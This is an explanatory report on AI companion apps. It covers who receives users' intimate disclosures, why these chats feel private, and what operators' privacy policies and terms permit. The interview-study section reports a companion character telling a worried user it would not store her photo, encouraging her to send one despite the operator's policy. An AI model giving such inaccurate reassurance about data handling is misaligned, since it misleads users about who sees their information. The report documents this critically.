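# Perceived intimacy and privacy policies in AI companion apps

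## What is a companion app, and who receives what users tell it?

An AI companion app mainly offers an ongoing friendly, romantic or supportive relationship with an AI character. The user picks or designs the character, gives it a name and often a face, and then writes or speaks to it over weeks or years. A large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to continue a conversation, generates the character's replies. The company that runs the app, its operator, holds the conversations. The operator usually reserves the right in its privacy policy and terms of service to store them, and often to use them for purposes other than generating replies. Users write to the character about sex, illness, money and old traumas, and many experience the exchange as private.

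A companion app differs from an ordinary chatbot in offering a relationship. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining companion chatbot*, writes that a general assistant's session ends once it answers a question, while a companion keeps the same character and remembers earlier conversations. Counting the apps requires a stricter definition. For *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026) searched Apple's and Google's app stores in October 2025 for "AI Companion", "AI Girlfriend" and "AI Boyfriend". They kept apps whose store pages promised a character with a lasting identity, free conversation instead of a menu of replies, and answers that an AI model writes during the conversation. After they excluded apps whose characters had a specific job, such as an AI tattoo designer, 489 remained. They judged the apps by their store pages, so some of the 489 may not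 deliver what they advertise.

ChatGPT does not meet these criteria because it has a name but no lasting social identity. Many people ignore this distinction, and the history of the apps helps explain why.

### How the apps came about, and how many people use them

Chatbots go back to ELIZA in the 1960s, but Microsoft's XiaoIce, from 2014, was among the first that a company designed for long, emotionally engaging conversation. Replika followed in November 2017. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, has said that she turned a dead friend's text messages into a chatbot and built the product out of that experience. Character.AI, where users write and share characters, apparently dates from 2022, since a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives the company's own count of four years as an active platform. By then language models could talk about almost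 anything, and people began to find partners in general chatbots too. *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 17 people who had had an AI partner, only one of whom had set out to date an AI. Four of the 17 named ChatGPT and no other app. One had gone to it for workout advice and later had custom-made rings and a wedding ceremony, and another had wanted help with a legal case.

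The most recent user figures for a single app come from Character.AI's bankruptcy case. The app's operator announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it had filed for bankruptcy in order to sell the company. Its chief executive then declared under oath that about 12 million people used the app each month, for an average of about 120 minutes a day, according to Rijo's *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (2026). KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) adds from the company's filings that at least 2 million of them were minors. In January 2026, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) had put the monthly figure above 20 million in a complaint against the company. Some of the drop may be real, since the operator had begun to bar under-18s from open-ended chats in October 2025, but the declaration leaves unclear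 whether the 12 million figure predates that change. Another filing's count of about 163 million current and past users may matter more for privacy, because people's chats are not removed when they stop using the app. Replika's total, which also includes past users, passed 40 million in 2025.

Estimates of how many Americans use chatbots for companionship depend on what the survey asks. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 4% of US adults said they ever use chatbots for companionship and 10% said they do so for emotional support or advice. A survey from Elon University three months later produced a figure of 27%. That figure, in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), covers any adult internet user who had turned to a general chatbot for at least one of a list of personal purposes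 in the past six months. Elon University's *Elon research on Americans' use of AI companions* includes entertainment and relationship advice among those purposes. Pew's 4% is therefore the better guide to how many Americans would say they have a companion. The higher figures also matter, because someone who asks a chatbot about a failing marriage discloses much the same information whether or not they call it a friend.

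### Where one message goes

Suppose a woman types into her companion app, "I lost my job in March and my husband still doesn't know." The screen shows only her and the character, but the character is software that the operator runs, and it cannot receive or keep anything on its own.

A user's message goes to the operator's servers, where the operator usually stores it, at least so that the character can refer to it later. In a sample of 30 apps that Brigham and colleagues tried, three operators disclosed on their Google Play pages that they do not encrypt data in transit, so others on the same network might be able to read it.

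To generate a reply, the operator sends the message to a language model, normally with the character's description and part of the earlier conversation, which the model needs to answer in character. If the operator rents the model from another company, that company receives all of this, and the user may never learn its name. The operator of Jupi AI, one of the apps in the sample, writes in its policy that it does not train models on users' data but that outside model providers might. Photos can also go to other companies. EVA AI's operator, for example, sends images from the chat to an outside service that recognises objects in them.

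People may also read the messages. Operators moderate chats, partly with software that looks for banned or dangerous content, and five of the people Ma and colleagues interviewed had encountered moderators. Brigham and colleagues also cite the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which data workers describe their own jobs, as a sign that people may help moderate the conversations and even write the character's replies. That evidence is thin because the three researchers used the apps as ordinary customers, who cannot see who reads their messages.

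Advertising and analytics companies mostly receive data about users' devices and activity rather than the words of their conversations. They often collect it through third-party trackers, which are pieces of another company's code embedded in an app or site to report on the user's activity. Rijo reports that Character.AI's operator has shown in-app adverts through several advertising networks since mid-2025. Operators in the sample most often disclosed sharing a device identifier, a number that lets companies recognise the same phone in different apps. Eight of the apps displayed a request to follow the user's activity in other apps and on websites. Even if a tracker never transmits what the user writes, it can report that their phone opened an app with "AI Girlfriend" in its name at one in the morning, which is useful to advertisers. The store disclosures are written by the operators, so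 they show what companies admit to sharing.

Age-check companies also receive some users' personal information. Character.AI and Jupi AI offered checks through Persona and Yoti, which compare a photo or face scan with an identity document. These companies don't need users' messages, but their records can link a legal name to an account the user may have thought was anonymous.

In 16 of the 30 apps Brigham and colleagues examined, users could publish the characters they made, so a user may be talking to a stranger's character. Creators do not necessarily see other people's chats with their characters, but they do control the characters. One woman Ma and colleagues interviewed fell in love with somebody else's character and lost access when its creator withdrew it, which she called "a kind of breakup". A few apps also have group rooms, where everyone present can read the messages. If an app's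 operator fails, as Character.AI's did, a buyer may want the stored conversations.

Not every app involves all of these parties. An operator that runs its own model, carries no adverts and does not let users share characters could involve very few of them. Users cannot tell from the chat window which parties are involved.

### The documents and the moment of accepting them

The privacy policy is the operator's notice of what personal data it collects, why, and who receives it, though it may not list the recipients. Users have no part in drafting it. The terms of service are the contract for using the app, and they often contain a content licence, in which users who accept the terms grant the operator permission over their own messages. Together, the two documents determine how much secondary use the operator may make of a conversation, meaning use for something other than replying to the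 user, such as model training or marketing. The wording of these documents varies considerably between operators.

Accepting a companion app's terms and privacy policy takes about a second. Small print near the button that creates the account states that by continuing, the user agrees to the terms and has read the policy, with a link to each. Tapping the button counts as agreement whether or not she has opened the links. Brigham and colleagues looked for the documents of their 30 apps through the links in the app stores and found a privacy policy for 27 and working terms for only 18. The user accepts before she has written a word, when she is merely curious about the app and has no idea that she will one day tell it about her job. The app does not show her the documents again when she does.

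### What is wrong with the extra recipients?

Almost any online service passes data to other companies, and people mostly put up with it. Two theories of privacy help explain why this might be worse when the service is a companion app.

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, developed contextual integrity, the theory that privacy is violated when information flows against the norms of the setting in which it was shared. Information can therefore be passed on without violating privacy. Patients expect doctors to send their results to a specialist, but would be appalled if the same results reached their employer. To judge a flow, the theory describes it by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle, meaning the condition on which the information passes, such as "in confidence"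 or "because the law requires it". Changing any one of these may make an acceptable flow unacceptable. The following comparison applies the parameters to the woman's secret, first as told to a friend and then as told to a companion.

| Parameter | Told to a friend | Told to a companion |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The woman | The woman |
| Subject | The woman and her husband | The woman and her husband |
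| Type of information | A lost job, a secret within a marriage | The same, plus a record of when and how she uses the app |
| Recipient | The friend | The operator and the companies and people it brings in |
| Transmission principle | In confidence | On the terms she accepted at sign-up |

A user knows what she said and whom it concerns, but the chat window does not show her that the recipient and the condition under which she shared it have changed.

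The analysis depends on which setting's norms apply. Azam, Karim and Das (2026), who studied 2,909 Reddit posts for *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion*, think that users often judge companion apps by the expectations of companionship or intimate exchange, not those of a generic digital service. That seems right. An operator could argue that its app is just an online service, where any adult should expect storage and reuse, but operators who sell the product as a friend or a girlfriend are badly placed to object when users judge it as one. The norms of friendship still permit some of what appears on the right-hand side of the table. Friends remember what they hear, so a stored memory can fit. The people Ma and colleagues interviewed accepted a character that recalled what they had told it, but found the idea of one that looked them up unprompted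 invasive. A friend might also break a confidence to save a life, which is roughly the case for having moderators look at messages about suicide. Sharing messages with an advertising network is much harder to reconcile with the norms of friendship.

Communication scholar Sandra Petronio's theory of communication privacy management takes the perspective of the person who confides. In this theory, people treat those they confide in as co-owners of the information, bound by rules about passing it on. Friends sometimes state the rules ("don't tell my husband") but more often take them for granted. Each confidence creates a boundary around the people who share it. When someone breaks a rule, or the co-owners turn out to have understood it differently, the result is boundary turbulence, Petronio's term for the anger, sense of betrayal, and new, usually tighter rules that follow.

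Users do bring the idea of co-ownership into these apps, and some treat the character as a co-owner. One woman in the interviews posted intimate chats online, then cried with guilt because she had not asked her AI partner's permission. She deleted the posts before she confessed to him. The study interviewed seventeen volunteers, recruited largely through online communities, so it cannot show how common this is. Still, her case strains the theory because she worked out the rules with a character that cannot keep or break them, while the operator, which can, had set its own rules in the terms before she "met" the character. Turbulence is then likely whenever the operator does something with the chats that the user thought she and the character had ruled out. Azam and colleagues use the theory in much this way to explain why people react so strongly when they learn that a company has kept or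 reused an intimate conversation.

### The three parts of the gap

The contradiction between intimacy and data collection in these apps is better treated as three separate gaps, though writers often describe it as one.

Users' sense of who receives what they tell a companion app can differ from what its privacy policy says. A woman may feel that she has told one confidant, but the operator's policy allows several recipients.

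A privacy discrepancy is a difference between a companion character's statements about data and the app's privacy policy. Suppose a user asks the character whether anyone else will see her message, and it replies that her secret is safe. If the policy lets staff review chats, that reply is a privacy discrepancy. She could come across one by asking a practical question, without having felt any special intimacy.

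The last gap is between what the documents say and what the apps do. An operator might state that it shares nothing with advertisers, while tracking code in its app sends them a device identifier every time the app opens.

Each gap needs its own kind of evidence. Interviews and surveys can reveal what users feel. Finding privacy discrepancies requires questioning the characters and checking their answers against the policies. Testing whether an app follows its policy requires recording the traffic leaving the phone or looking inside the company. Closing one gap may not close the others. An operator could follow its policy exactly, and even offer a character that describes it accurately when asked, while most users never ask and still feel that they are talking to one friend.

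## Why do conversations with a companion feel private?

Most people who confide in a companion know that they are writing to a program. Chiu and Foote (2026), in *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations*, interviewed 15 people who used apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Kindroid, and most did not regard the AI as conscious or able to act for itself. Several were still more willing to turn to it for support than to people they knew. A mistaken belief that the AI is conscious therefore explains little of why these conversations feel private. Researchers have offered several other explanations, with evidence ranging from randomised trials to passing remarks in interviews. All of them concern how the character comes across to the user, not what the operator does with the message afterwards.

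### Reacting to a program as to a person

The oldest explanation, which psychologists call the computers-are-social-actors account, is that people apply social habits such as politeness to machines that speak or respond, without thinking about it. When people confide in someone, they expect the listener to keep their secret, and they probably bring that expectation to a companion app too.

Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, had 492 students in Germany each spend about 15 minutes swapping answers with an unseen partner, using questions that psychologists designed to make strangers feel close. Real students or Google's PaLM 2 model had written the partner's answers in advance. The students then rated the closeness on a nine-step scale. Those who believed that their partner was an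 AI still felt about one step closer by the end, finishing at 3.72 on average, against 4.17 for those who believed that their partner was human. They also wrote less, about 182 words against 198, but the share of personal and emotional words in their answers was the same, so on this measure they were no more guarded.

Other experiments have had mixed results on whether the label matters. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes a study in which Guy Laban and colleagues had 22 adults talk to two chatbots that used the same language. Participants opened up more to the one introduced as human, though the sample is too small to settle the matter. In an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues, summarised in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), emotional disclosure had comparable effects whether people thought they were talking to a chatbot or a person.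 Trained humans wrote the replies in both cases, so the experiment tested only the effect of what people believed.

### Trading confidences

*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection* sets out a standard model in which people become closer when one discloses something and the other's response makes the speaker feel understood, validated and cared for. A language model can easily produce such responses. It can also produce personal disclosures of its own, which prompt the user to disclose something in return. Ma and colleagues interviewed a man who began by asking his AI partner about herself "and her mind", and then told her his first name, age and the country he lived in.

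Experiments offer modest support for this exchange. In the part of the German study where every student believed the partner was human, the AI's answers to the more emotional questions contained more words about the self, feelings and other people than the human answers did. Students who read the AI's answers used slightly more such words themselves, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. The partner's level of disclosure accounted for about 3% of the variation in the students' own. Counting these words also doesn't show whether a student shared a secret or described a birthday party. A three-week chatbot study by Lee and colleagues, also summarised in *Before Bringing It Up*, found that users disclosed more deeply when the chatbot disclosed things about itself. But *You Go First*, an experiment with 86 people on whether a chatbot's self-disclosure helps a friendship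 form, reported no significant difference in its preliminary results.

When friends exchange secrets, each gains some security because either could expose the other. A companion character's secrets don't provide this security, because the model makes them up and repeating them couldn't embarrass the character. Users who trade secrets with a character may feel mutual trust without the protection that normally comes with it.

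The largest experiment suggests that people are willing to share personal information with an AI even when it isn't warm towards them. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 UK adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal workings to make some versions cold and formal and others relationship-seeking, with humour, simulated emotion and personal revelations. Each week participants rated, out of 100, how comfortable they felt sharing personal information. People who talked to the relationship-seeking versions scored 2.47 points higher than those who talked to the colder ones, but the average across all versions was 68.2. Other signs of attachment, such as sadness when the conversations ended, averaged between 42 and 50.

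The subject of the conversation made more difference. Participants assigned to emotional topics scored 6.66 points higher on comfort than those who debated UK policy, and the gap grew from about 4 points in the first week to 9 in the last. The ratings measure comfort, not what participants disclosed. The participants had also joined a supervised study with ethics approval, which probably made them more trusting than they would be of an unfamiliar app.

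### No judgement, at any hour

The reason users give most often is that the character will not judge them. One user told Chiu and Foote that it is easier to tell Replika things because "she's just a bot, so she's not going to judge you". For *The Real Her*, Zhang and Li (2025) interviewed 14 women in China who had intimate relationships with AI companions, and one said that with people, she worried about their emotional reactions. Ray Djufril and colleagues collected written accounts from 29 Replika users, who felt safer disclosing things to Replika because they saw it as free of human prejudice, according to PsyPost's *New study finds users are marrying and having virtual children*. These are users' own explanations, and people do not always know why they disclose things.

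In *Digital Confessions* (2024), 286 people each talked to either a human or a chatbot, whose replies showed more or less empathy. People who talked to the chatbot feared judgement less but also trusted their partner less, and both groups rated their own disclosures as equally intimate. The only factor that directly affected these ratings was how anonymous people felt. This suggests that users of a companion app can distrust it somewhat and still tell it a great deal, provided they feel that nobody there knows who they are.

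Absence of judgement cannot be the whole explanation, though. In *Chatting about the unaccepted*, a two-week study of 193 people, participants admitted reading news sources that others frown on more often to a chatbot than in an ordinary web survey, which also involves no judgement. Feelings of intimacy did not account for the difference. Disclosure also fell over the two weeks, which does not fit well with the view that people steadily open up to a chatbot as they get used to it.

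The effect of constant availability is harder to isolate because it comes with everything else the character offers. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) points out that users need not fear annoying the character by returning too often, which removes one ordinary reason for holding back. Constant availability probably matters most to people with nobody else to call. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI and found that those with smaller social networks were more willing to disclose personal things to chatbots. The association was weak (a standardised coefficient of −0.10), and a single survey cannot show which came first. Nine of the 17 people interviewed by Ma and colleagues felt lonely or lacked support, and for them privacy came second to having someone to talk to. One woman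 said of her AI partner, "I'm gonna choose her over privacy every single day."

### Memory and marketing

A character that remembers last week's conversation seems to know the user. People told Chiu and Foote that this made them feel "seen" or "heard", and some shared more than they had meant to. Several said they were more careful with ChatGPT, which one compared to a very intelligent box. Some worried more that the company might lose their conversations than that it held too much about them. Kirk and colleagues tested the effect of memory by giving only some of their models access to earlier chats. This made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the AI. Either memory matters less than users suppose, or its effect takes longer than a month to develop.

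Memory also shows users, inside the chat, that somebody stores what they write. One man in the romance interviews said it would be scary if his AI partner suddenly used his real name, and Azam and colleagues describe a Reddit user who found a bot's stored memories of past trauma intolerable. *Before Bringing It Up* distinguishes keeping information from having permission to use it. Its interviewees wanted a companion not to reopen closed topics. Users seem to expect the tact of a friend who can know about a miscarriage for years and never mention it first.

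Marketing is the explanation with the least evidence. Replika's operator presents it as a chatbot for emotional support and companionship, according to The Debrief's *She was and is pregnant with my babies*, and for a fee users can set the relationship to "romantic partner". Such an offer naturally invites secrets. But someone who downloads an app that promises a confidant probably wants to confide already, so the advertising may attract people who would talk anyway. People also don't need an advertisement to confide in a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 AI models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour and found a rise of nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale. General chatbots, which are not sold as romantic partners, have been moving in the same direction.

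### What people tell an AI partner as they grow close

Ma and colleagues interviewed 17 people about disclosure through a whole relationship with an AI. They recruited the participants between April and July 2025 in Asia, Europe and North America, and talked to each for 40 to 90 minutes in English or Chinese. The participants had used 14 platforms: five general chatbots, six companion apps and three role-play apps. The interviewers asked about three relationship stages, which they took from research on human couples.

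In the first stage, exploration, people mostly played around and disclosed little. As they moved into the second, intimacy, all 17 described looser boundaries. Thirteen disclosed personal details, which across the group included sexual experiences, traumatic memories, their financial situation, medical conditions and gossip about other people. One man found it "difficult to think of something I wouldn't share with her". The interviewers weakened this evidence by asking what kinds of information people "start sharing" as a relationship deepens, which assumes that boundaries loosen. Still, *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites a study by Skjuve and colleagues that followed users over time and also found that trust and disclosure deepened.

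The characters' replies sometimes encouraged users to share personal information. One woman wanted to send her AI partner a photo but told it she was worried about privacy. It replied that she need not worry and that it would not store the picture, and she sent one of herself in a new dress by the sea. Replies could also discourage sharing, as when a man who used Character.AI stopped sending pictures of his face because the character objected to them. Some people treated the AI's opinion like a partner's in other decisions. Two agreed to the interview partly because their AI encouraged it, and several potential participants declined after consulting theirs.

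Dissolution, the last stage, differs most from its human counterpart. After a human break-up, people often delete messages and worry about what the other person will do with the rest, but 11 of the 17 interviewees wanted to preserve the record. One man moved his partner to another platform but left the old chats where they were, because "that body is still part of her in a way". Leaving is fairly common. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, and 108 of the 439 who answered again had stopped using chatbots altogether. If former users elsewhere feel as these interviewees did, many of the most intimate records will stay with operators long after the relationship has ended, because users want them kept.

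Closeness did not make the participants carefree. The table gives the number of the 17 who described each experience, and the groups overlap.

| What participants described | Number out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Boundaries that loosened as closeness grew | 17 |
| Disclosing personal details as the relationship developed | 13 |
| Fear that other people might see the conversations | 11 |
| Disguising their own or other people's identity | 9 |
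| Worry about how the platform monitors and uses data | 7 |
| Keeping the AI apart from everyday life | 7 |
| Worry about what the character might remember or find out | 6 |
| Limiting how the platform may use their data | 5 |
| Little practical worry about privacy | 5 |

The woman who sent the photo was also worried. The setting that stops the operator from training on her chats was tucked away in a corner, and when she found it, she felt "as if I had been deceived all along". Others had found reasons not to worry. One man trusted a small company because he had talked to its chief executive on Discord, and another participant thought of her data as "one drop of water in the sea".

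### Users who play a part or hold things back

An intimate conversation does not necessarily tell the operator anything about the user's life, because it may be role-play. *The User-In-Context Framework* reports that some users treat the relationship as a game, some use it for self-reflection, and others experience it as a real bond. Much of what people write on Character.AI is fiction. Of the 1,131 users whom Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed, 237 donated their chats. Romantic role-play appeared in 68.0% of the donated sessions, and dark or taboo role-play in 30.7%.

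However, role-play can turn into confiding. In the same survey, only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, yet 51.0% used words like "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe the relationship. About 80% of the chat donors who came mainly for entertainment had also sought emotional support. Several people told Ma and colleagues that role-play protected them, but admitted that parts of their real selves slipped in as trust grew. Playing a made-up character also does little to protect people from shame if their conversations become public. One man who mixed invented details with real ones said he would feel deeply ashamed if his sexual conversations were exposed.

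Other users write as themselves but leave out some personal details. Those Chiu and Foote interviewed withheld full names, photos or social security numbers, and some signed up with false names or spare email addresses. One reasoned that text could not "really be traced back" but a face could. Zhang and Li likewise found that some women gave their companions only a general sense of themselves, while others used their real identities. Habits may also vary by region. A researcher quoted by Leiden University (2026) says Europeans tend to be more cautious about sharing personal information.

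These precautions work better against some readers than others. If the chats leaked, a false name might keep a colleague from recognising the writer. It does much less to hide the writer from an operator that holds a device identifier, or an age-check company that has seen a passport. Even without such records, a reader can sometimes identify the writer from chats that mention a town, a job and a sister's illness.

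### Which listener do users have in mind?

Chiu and Foote offer a way to make sense of people who choose an AI companion because no acquaintance will hear, and who consider it more private than a friend even though a friend would keep no transcript. They use the communication scholar Philipp Masur's distinction between horizontal privacy, which is privacy from other people such as friends, relatives and colleagues, and vertical privacy, which is privacy from institutions such as companies and governments. When two friends text, their privacy from each other is horizontal and their privacy from the phone company is vertical. A companion app takes the place of both the friend and the phone company.

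When users call the companion private, they mostly mean horizontal privacy, or privacy from other people. One user said that with Replika there is "no risk at all of someone like her telling somebody". A woman in the romance interviews said that people screenshot her chats and share them to gossip about her, which an AI would not do. These users are largely right on that point. A character has no mutual friends or grudges, and will not let a secret slip to someone the user knows. A woman hiding a lost job from her husband may be thinking only about this kind of privacy.

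Users would be wrong to think that nobody else is listening, but many of them don't think so. The typical attitude Chiu and Foote describe is trust in the companion and doubt about the company. Some of their interviewees had read the privacy rules before they began, others were resigned, and several doubted that deleting a chat would really erase it. For users like these, the gap between feeling and policy comes more from a judgement about which listener matters than from a false belief. One person included the company in the relationship, saying that the AI was free to share their conversations "with whatever tech family she feels comfortable with".

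The weakness in that judgement is that the two kinds of privacy can fail together. If an operator loses control of its chats, the very people a user was avoiding could see them. Most of the people Ma and colleagues interviewed, 11 in all, feared exposure, especially to friends, family and colleagues. One of them, a man in the Netherlands, was thinking of users who had discovered through a companion that they were gay and had told no one else. He asked what would happen if their parents or a wife found out.

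## What do the privacy policies and terms allow?

Privacy laws in many places require operators to publish what they do with personal data, so users who trust the character but not the company can check some of their doubts. *The Governance of Intimacy* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines the published policies of six platforms that offer AI romance. Three are Western (Nomi, Replika and Ani, a character in the chatbot Grok) and three are Chinese (Maoxiang, Zhumengdao and Xingye). All six run on large language models and rank high in downloads in their own markets.

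The researchers read each platform's privacy policy and terms of service using a checklist based partly on European, Californian and Chinese data protection law. As they read, they added questions about generative AI, such as whether operators train on conversations and whether users can refuse. Two of them coded every document separately, and the others checked passages and discussed doubtful cases. They did not calculate how often the coders agreed, so readers cannot tell how many classifications were uncertain. Most of the documents dated from 2025, but Nomi's privacy policy and Replika's terms dated from early 2023.

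All six operators say they collect account details, technical data about the device, and the conversations themselves, including voice recordings, pictures and the AI's replies. The operators of Grok and Replika state a purpose for each kind of data. Nomi's operator writes only that it collects what users "directly provide to us" or generate by using the service, which could be almost anything. Every operator reserves the right to use conversations both to run and to improve its product. Only Xingye's operator lists marketing as a purpose for using the conversations themselves.

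All six also acknowledge that they may share data with other companies, but none explains in detail what triggers this or how often it happens. Most say they keep data for as long as necessary, without specifying a period. Nomi's operator promises immediate and permanent deletion, though it also warns that messages may travel unencrypted. The operators of Maoxiang and Zhumengdao cite legal duties to keep logs. The three Western operators let "authorised personnel" read content, and Maoxiang's operator may send it to outside review companies. The Chinese operators check real names to find under-age users, which lets them link conversations to legal identities.

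All six may train their models on what users write. Only three offer a way to refuse.

| Platform | Way to refuse training | A clause that stands out |
|---|---|---|
| Grok (Ani) | A switch in the settings | A licence to share what users write for "any purpose" |
| Nomi | None | The operator may use content in a financing, sale or transfer of the service |
| Replika | None | A perpetual, irrevocable licence that the operator can extend to others |
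| Maoxiang | A switch, or a request to the company | Outside companies may review content |
| Zhumengdao | A request to the company | The operator may report information to the authorities |
| Xingye | None | Strict liability for users alongside the licence |

### Three ways of turning a conversation into company property

Zhan and colleagues identify three mechanisms behind these clauses. One of them, "default training appropriation", means that the operator may train on everything users write unless they object. Nomi, Replika and Xingye gave users no procedure for objecting.

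"Ownership reconstruction" concerns the content licence. Users of the Western apps keep the copyright in their messages, but the licence lets the operator do most of what an owner could do. A perpetual licence never expires, users cannot withdraw an irrevocable one, and a sublicensable one lets the operator pass the same rights to others.

"Intimate-history assetization" means treating the record of a relationship as something the company can sell or show to investors along with the rest of the business. Nomi's clause is the clearest case. The study's appendix also lists business transfers as a reason for sharing conversations at Grok, Replika and Xingye.

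These names suggest a plan, but the documents cannot establish one. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that companies may see companions as technical products and apply standard clauses to them, and that similar clauses appear in other AI services and in smart home platforms. They also did not test whether any operator uses the rights it reserves. They did find that none of the six sets of documents treats intimate conversation as a special category that needs stricter handling.

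### One message, clause by clause

Luka, which operates Replika, advertises it as "the AI friend to do life with". Suppose the woman who lost her job in March now writes to her Replika: "I'm back on antidepressants, and Mark still thinks I'm at work all day. Some days I can't see the point." The version of Replika's *Privacy Policy* on Luka's website in November 2026 determines what the company may do with that message.

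Her message breaks Luka's rules, which tell users not to share health information or other people's personal data. Because she mentioned Mark, she is "solely responsible" for making sure he receives notice of the policy, and she is supposed to tell Luka at once. Luka accepts that users may disclose sensitive information anyway. Where the law requires explicit consent for health data, Luka treats her as having given it if she keeps sending such information after seeing the notice.

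Luka keeps text messages for 24 months while the account is open, and photos and voice messages for 12 months. It keeps the character's memories and diary for as long as the account exists, and deletes them within 60 days of its closing. If the app saves "takes antidepressants" as a memory, that note can outlast the message it came from. Luka may close accounts that have been inactive for a year, but not if the user has ever bought anything, so it keeps the note when a former subscriber stops using the app without deleting her account.

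Luka may send a user's message to outside companies whose AI models write the character's answers. It promises to send only what is necessary and to remove identifying details first. Its contracts forbid those companies to train on the data and require them to delete it promptly, although they may keep it longer for security or legal reasons. Luka does not explain how it removes identifying details from a message whose content identifies the user.

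**Safety.** The last sentence may set off software that looks for signs of serious harm so that the app can show her sources of help. Luka also allows human review "where necessary", so an employee or contractor could read about the antidepressants.

Luka may take small portions of messages, anonymise them immediately, and use them to train its own safety systems and improve the chatbot. It promises not to use them to train other companies' models. Users can control advertising and analytics and delete their accounts, but the policy lists no setting to turn off this training. People in the European Economic Area and the UK can object to it. Once Luka has truly anonymised a passage, however, nobody could trace it to the user who wrote it in order to remove it.

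Luka, the company behind Replika, promises never to use conversations for advertising or share them with its advertising partners. Those partners, Meta, Google and the measurement company AppsFlyer, can still learn that a user signed up, what she paid and which device she used. In the United States, they may also receive a scrambled version of her email address, which they can match to her account with them. Under Replika's *Cookie Policy*, Americans get advertising cookies unless they opt out, while Europeans must agree first.

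**Other recipients.** Luka may pass her data to authorities that request it, and to a buyer of the company, including in a bankruptcy.

Luka's privacy policy allows less than a suspicious user might expect, especially on advertising, but its terms allow more. In the February 2023 version that Zhan and colleagues read, users granted Luka a perpetual and irrevocable licence to use their messages. Under the policy, Luka deletes messages after 24 months, yet its right to use them under that licence would never end.

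### How Replika's policy has changed

Luka's earlier documents were vaguer on some points and stricter on others. In *Smoke Screens and Scapegoats* (2024), Piispanen, Myllyviita and colleagues closely read Replika's privacy policy, terms and cookie policy and compared them with press reports and outside assessments such as Mozilla's critical product review, *Replika* (2024). At the time, Luka gave no retention periods and told users not to provide sensitive information if they did not want it processed. Its wording on deletion seemed to cover only data collected with consent, so the researchers could not tell what data Luka would keep after an erasure request. They also pointed out that even if Luka kept conversations out of its marketing, it advertised the models it improved with those conversations.

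The researchers' most concrete evidence came from a request one of them made to Luka on 28 March for a copy of the personal data it held about him. The company forwarded the request to the relevant department on 2 April, but he had received nothing by 10 August. European law normally gives a company one month to answer, or three if the request is complicated. This was a single request, though anyone could repeat the test. The paper's other findings warrant more caution, because the researchers deliberately chose what they called a well-known "shady case". They admit that relying on mostly hostile sources slanted the examination towards certain outcomes.

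Luka's current policy addresses some of their complaints, most obviously with its retention periods, but not every change favours users. According to a copy of the early 2023 policy posted by civile.it (2023), Luka used text messages to train Replika's models and did not share them with other companies. Luka now trains only on anonymised portions of messages, but it also sends conversations to outside AI companies.

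### The operators' reasons

An operator needs some of these permissions to run a companion. It must store and copy messages to show them on a user's new phone, and transmit them to get replies from a rented model. A licence to "reproduce" and "modify" what users write sounds more sinister than these ordinary operations. Luka's stated legal ground for them is that they are necessary to fulfil its contract with the user. That ground weakens when the user closes the account, and it does not justify a perpetual licence or one that covers publication.

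Safety is a good reason for some scanning and some human reading. Few people would want an operator to ignore a user who can't see the point of going on, and Luka says the law sometimes requires safety features. But safety justifies this only for messages that raise a concern, and operators often combine it with other reasons. Grok's operator, for instance, lets its staff review content to investigate misuse and to improve product features.

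The interests of the company and the individual user differ most clearly over using conversations to improve the model. Luka argues that it needs real conversations to prevent harmful replies, and a model trained without them would probably respond worse to people talking to a companion. But the woman in the example would get her reply whether or not Luka trained on her message. An operator could ask for volunteers instead, as Anthropic did with its general chatbot Claude until September 2025.

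### General chatbots

Anthropic's change of practice matters here because many people use general chatbots as companions. In May 2025, King, Klyman and colleagues collected 28 documents covering the chatbots of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI for *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025). They needed that many, including six for OpenAI, because the companies spread the relevant information across a main policy, separate policies for particular products, and help pages.

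King and colleagues concluded that all six developers train on conversations by default. For Amazon, they relied on a notice in the chatbot itself, because the written policies did not mention AI training. The six include Anthropic because it announced during the study that it would stop asking users' permission and instead let them opt out. Anthropic still promised that users could opt out in an entry of its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* newer than the January 2026 one.

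The paper's comparison table lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as offering a way to opt out, although the text describes Google's as unclear. Anthropic kept chats for five years, or 30 days if the user had opted out. Google kept chats for 18 months by default, but for three years if human reviewers had seen them. Both Google and OpenAI used reviewers and advised users not to enter anything they would not want others to see, much as Luka now asks people not to mention their health. Of the six developers, only Microsoft described removing names, addresses and sensitive details from chats before training. The developers generally excluded business customers' data from training by default, while individuals had to ask for this protection.

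These findings help answer a question Zhan and colleagues left open, whether romantic apps handle data differently from other AI services. Default training is common to both groups. The romantic apps look slightly worse on opt-outs, which three of six offer, compared with four of six general chatbots. In 2025, someone with an AI partner on ChatGPT could opt out of training, but could not have done so on Replika. These samples are too small to support a general rule, and companies revise these documents often.

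### When the policy and the terms disagree

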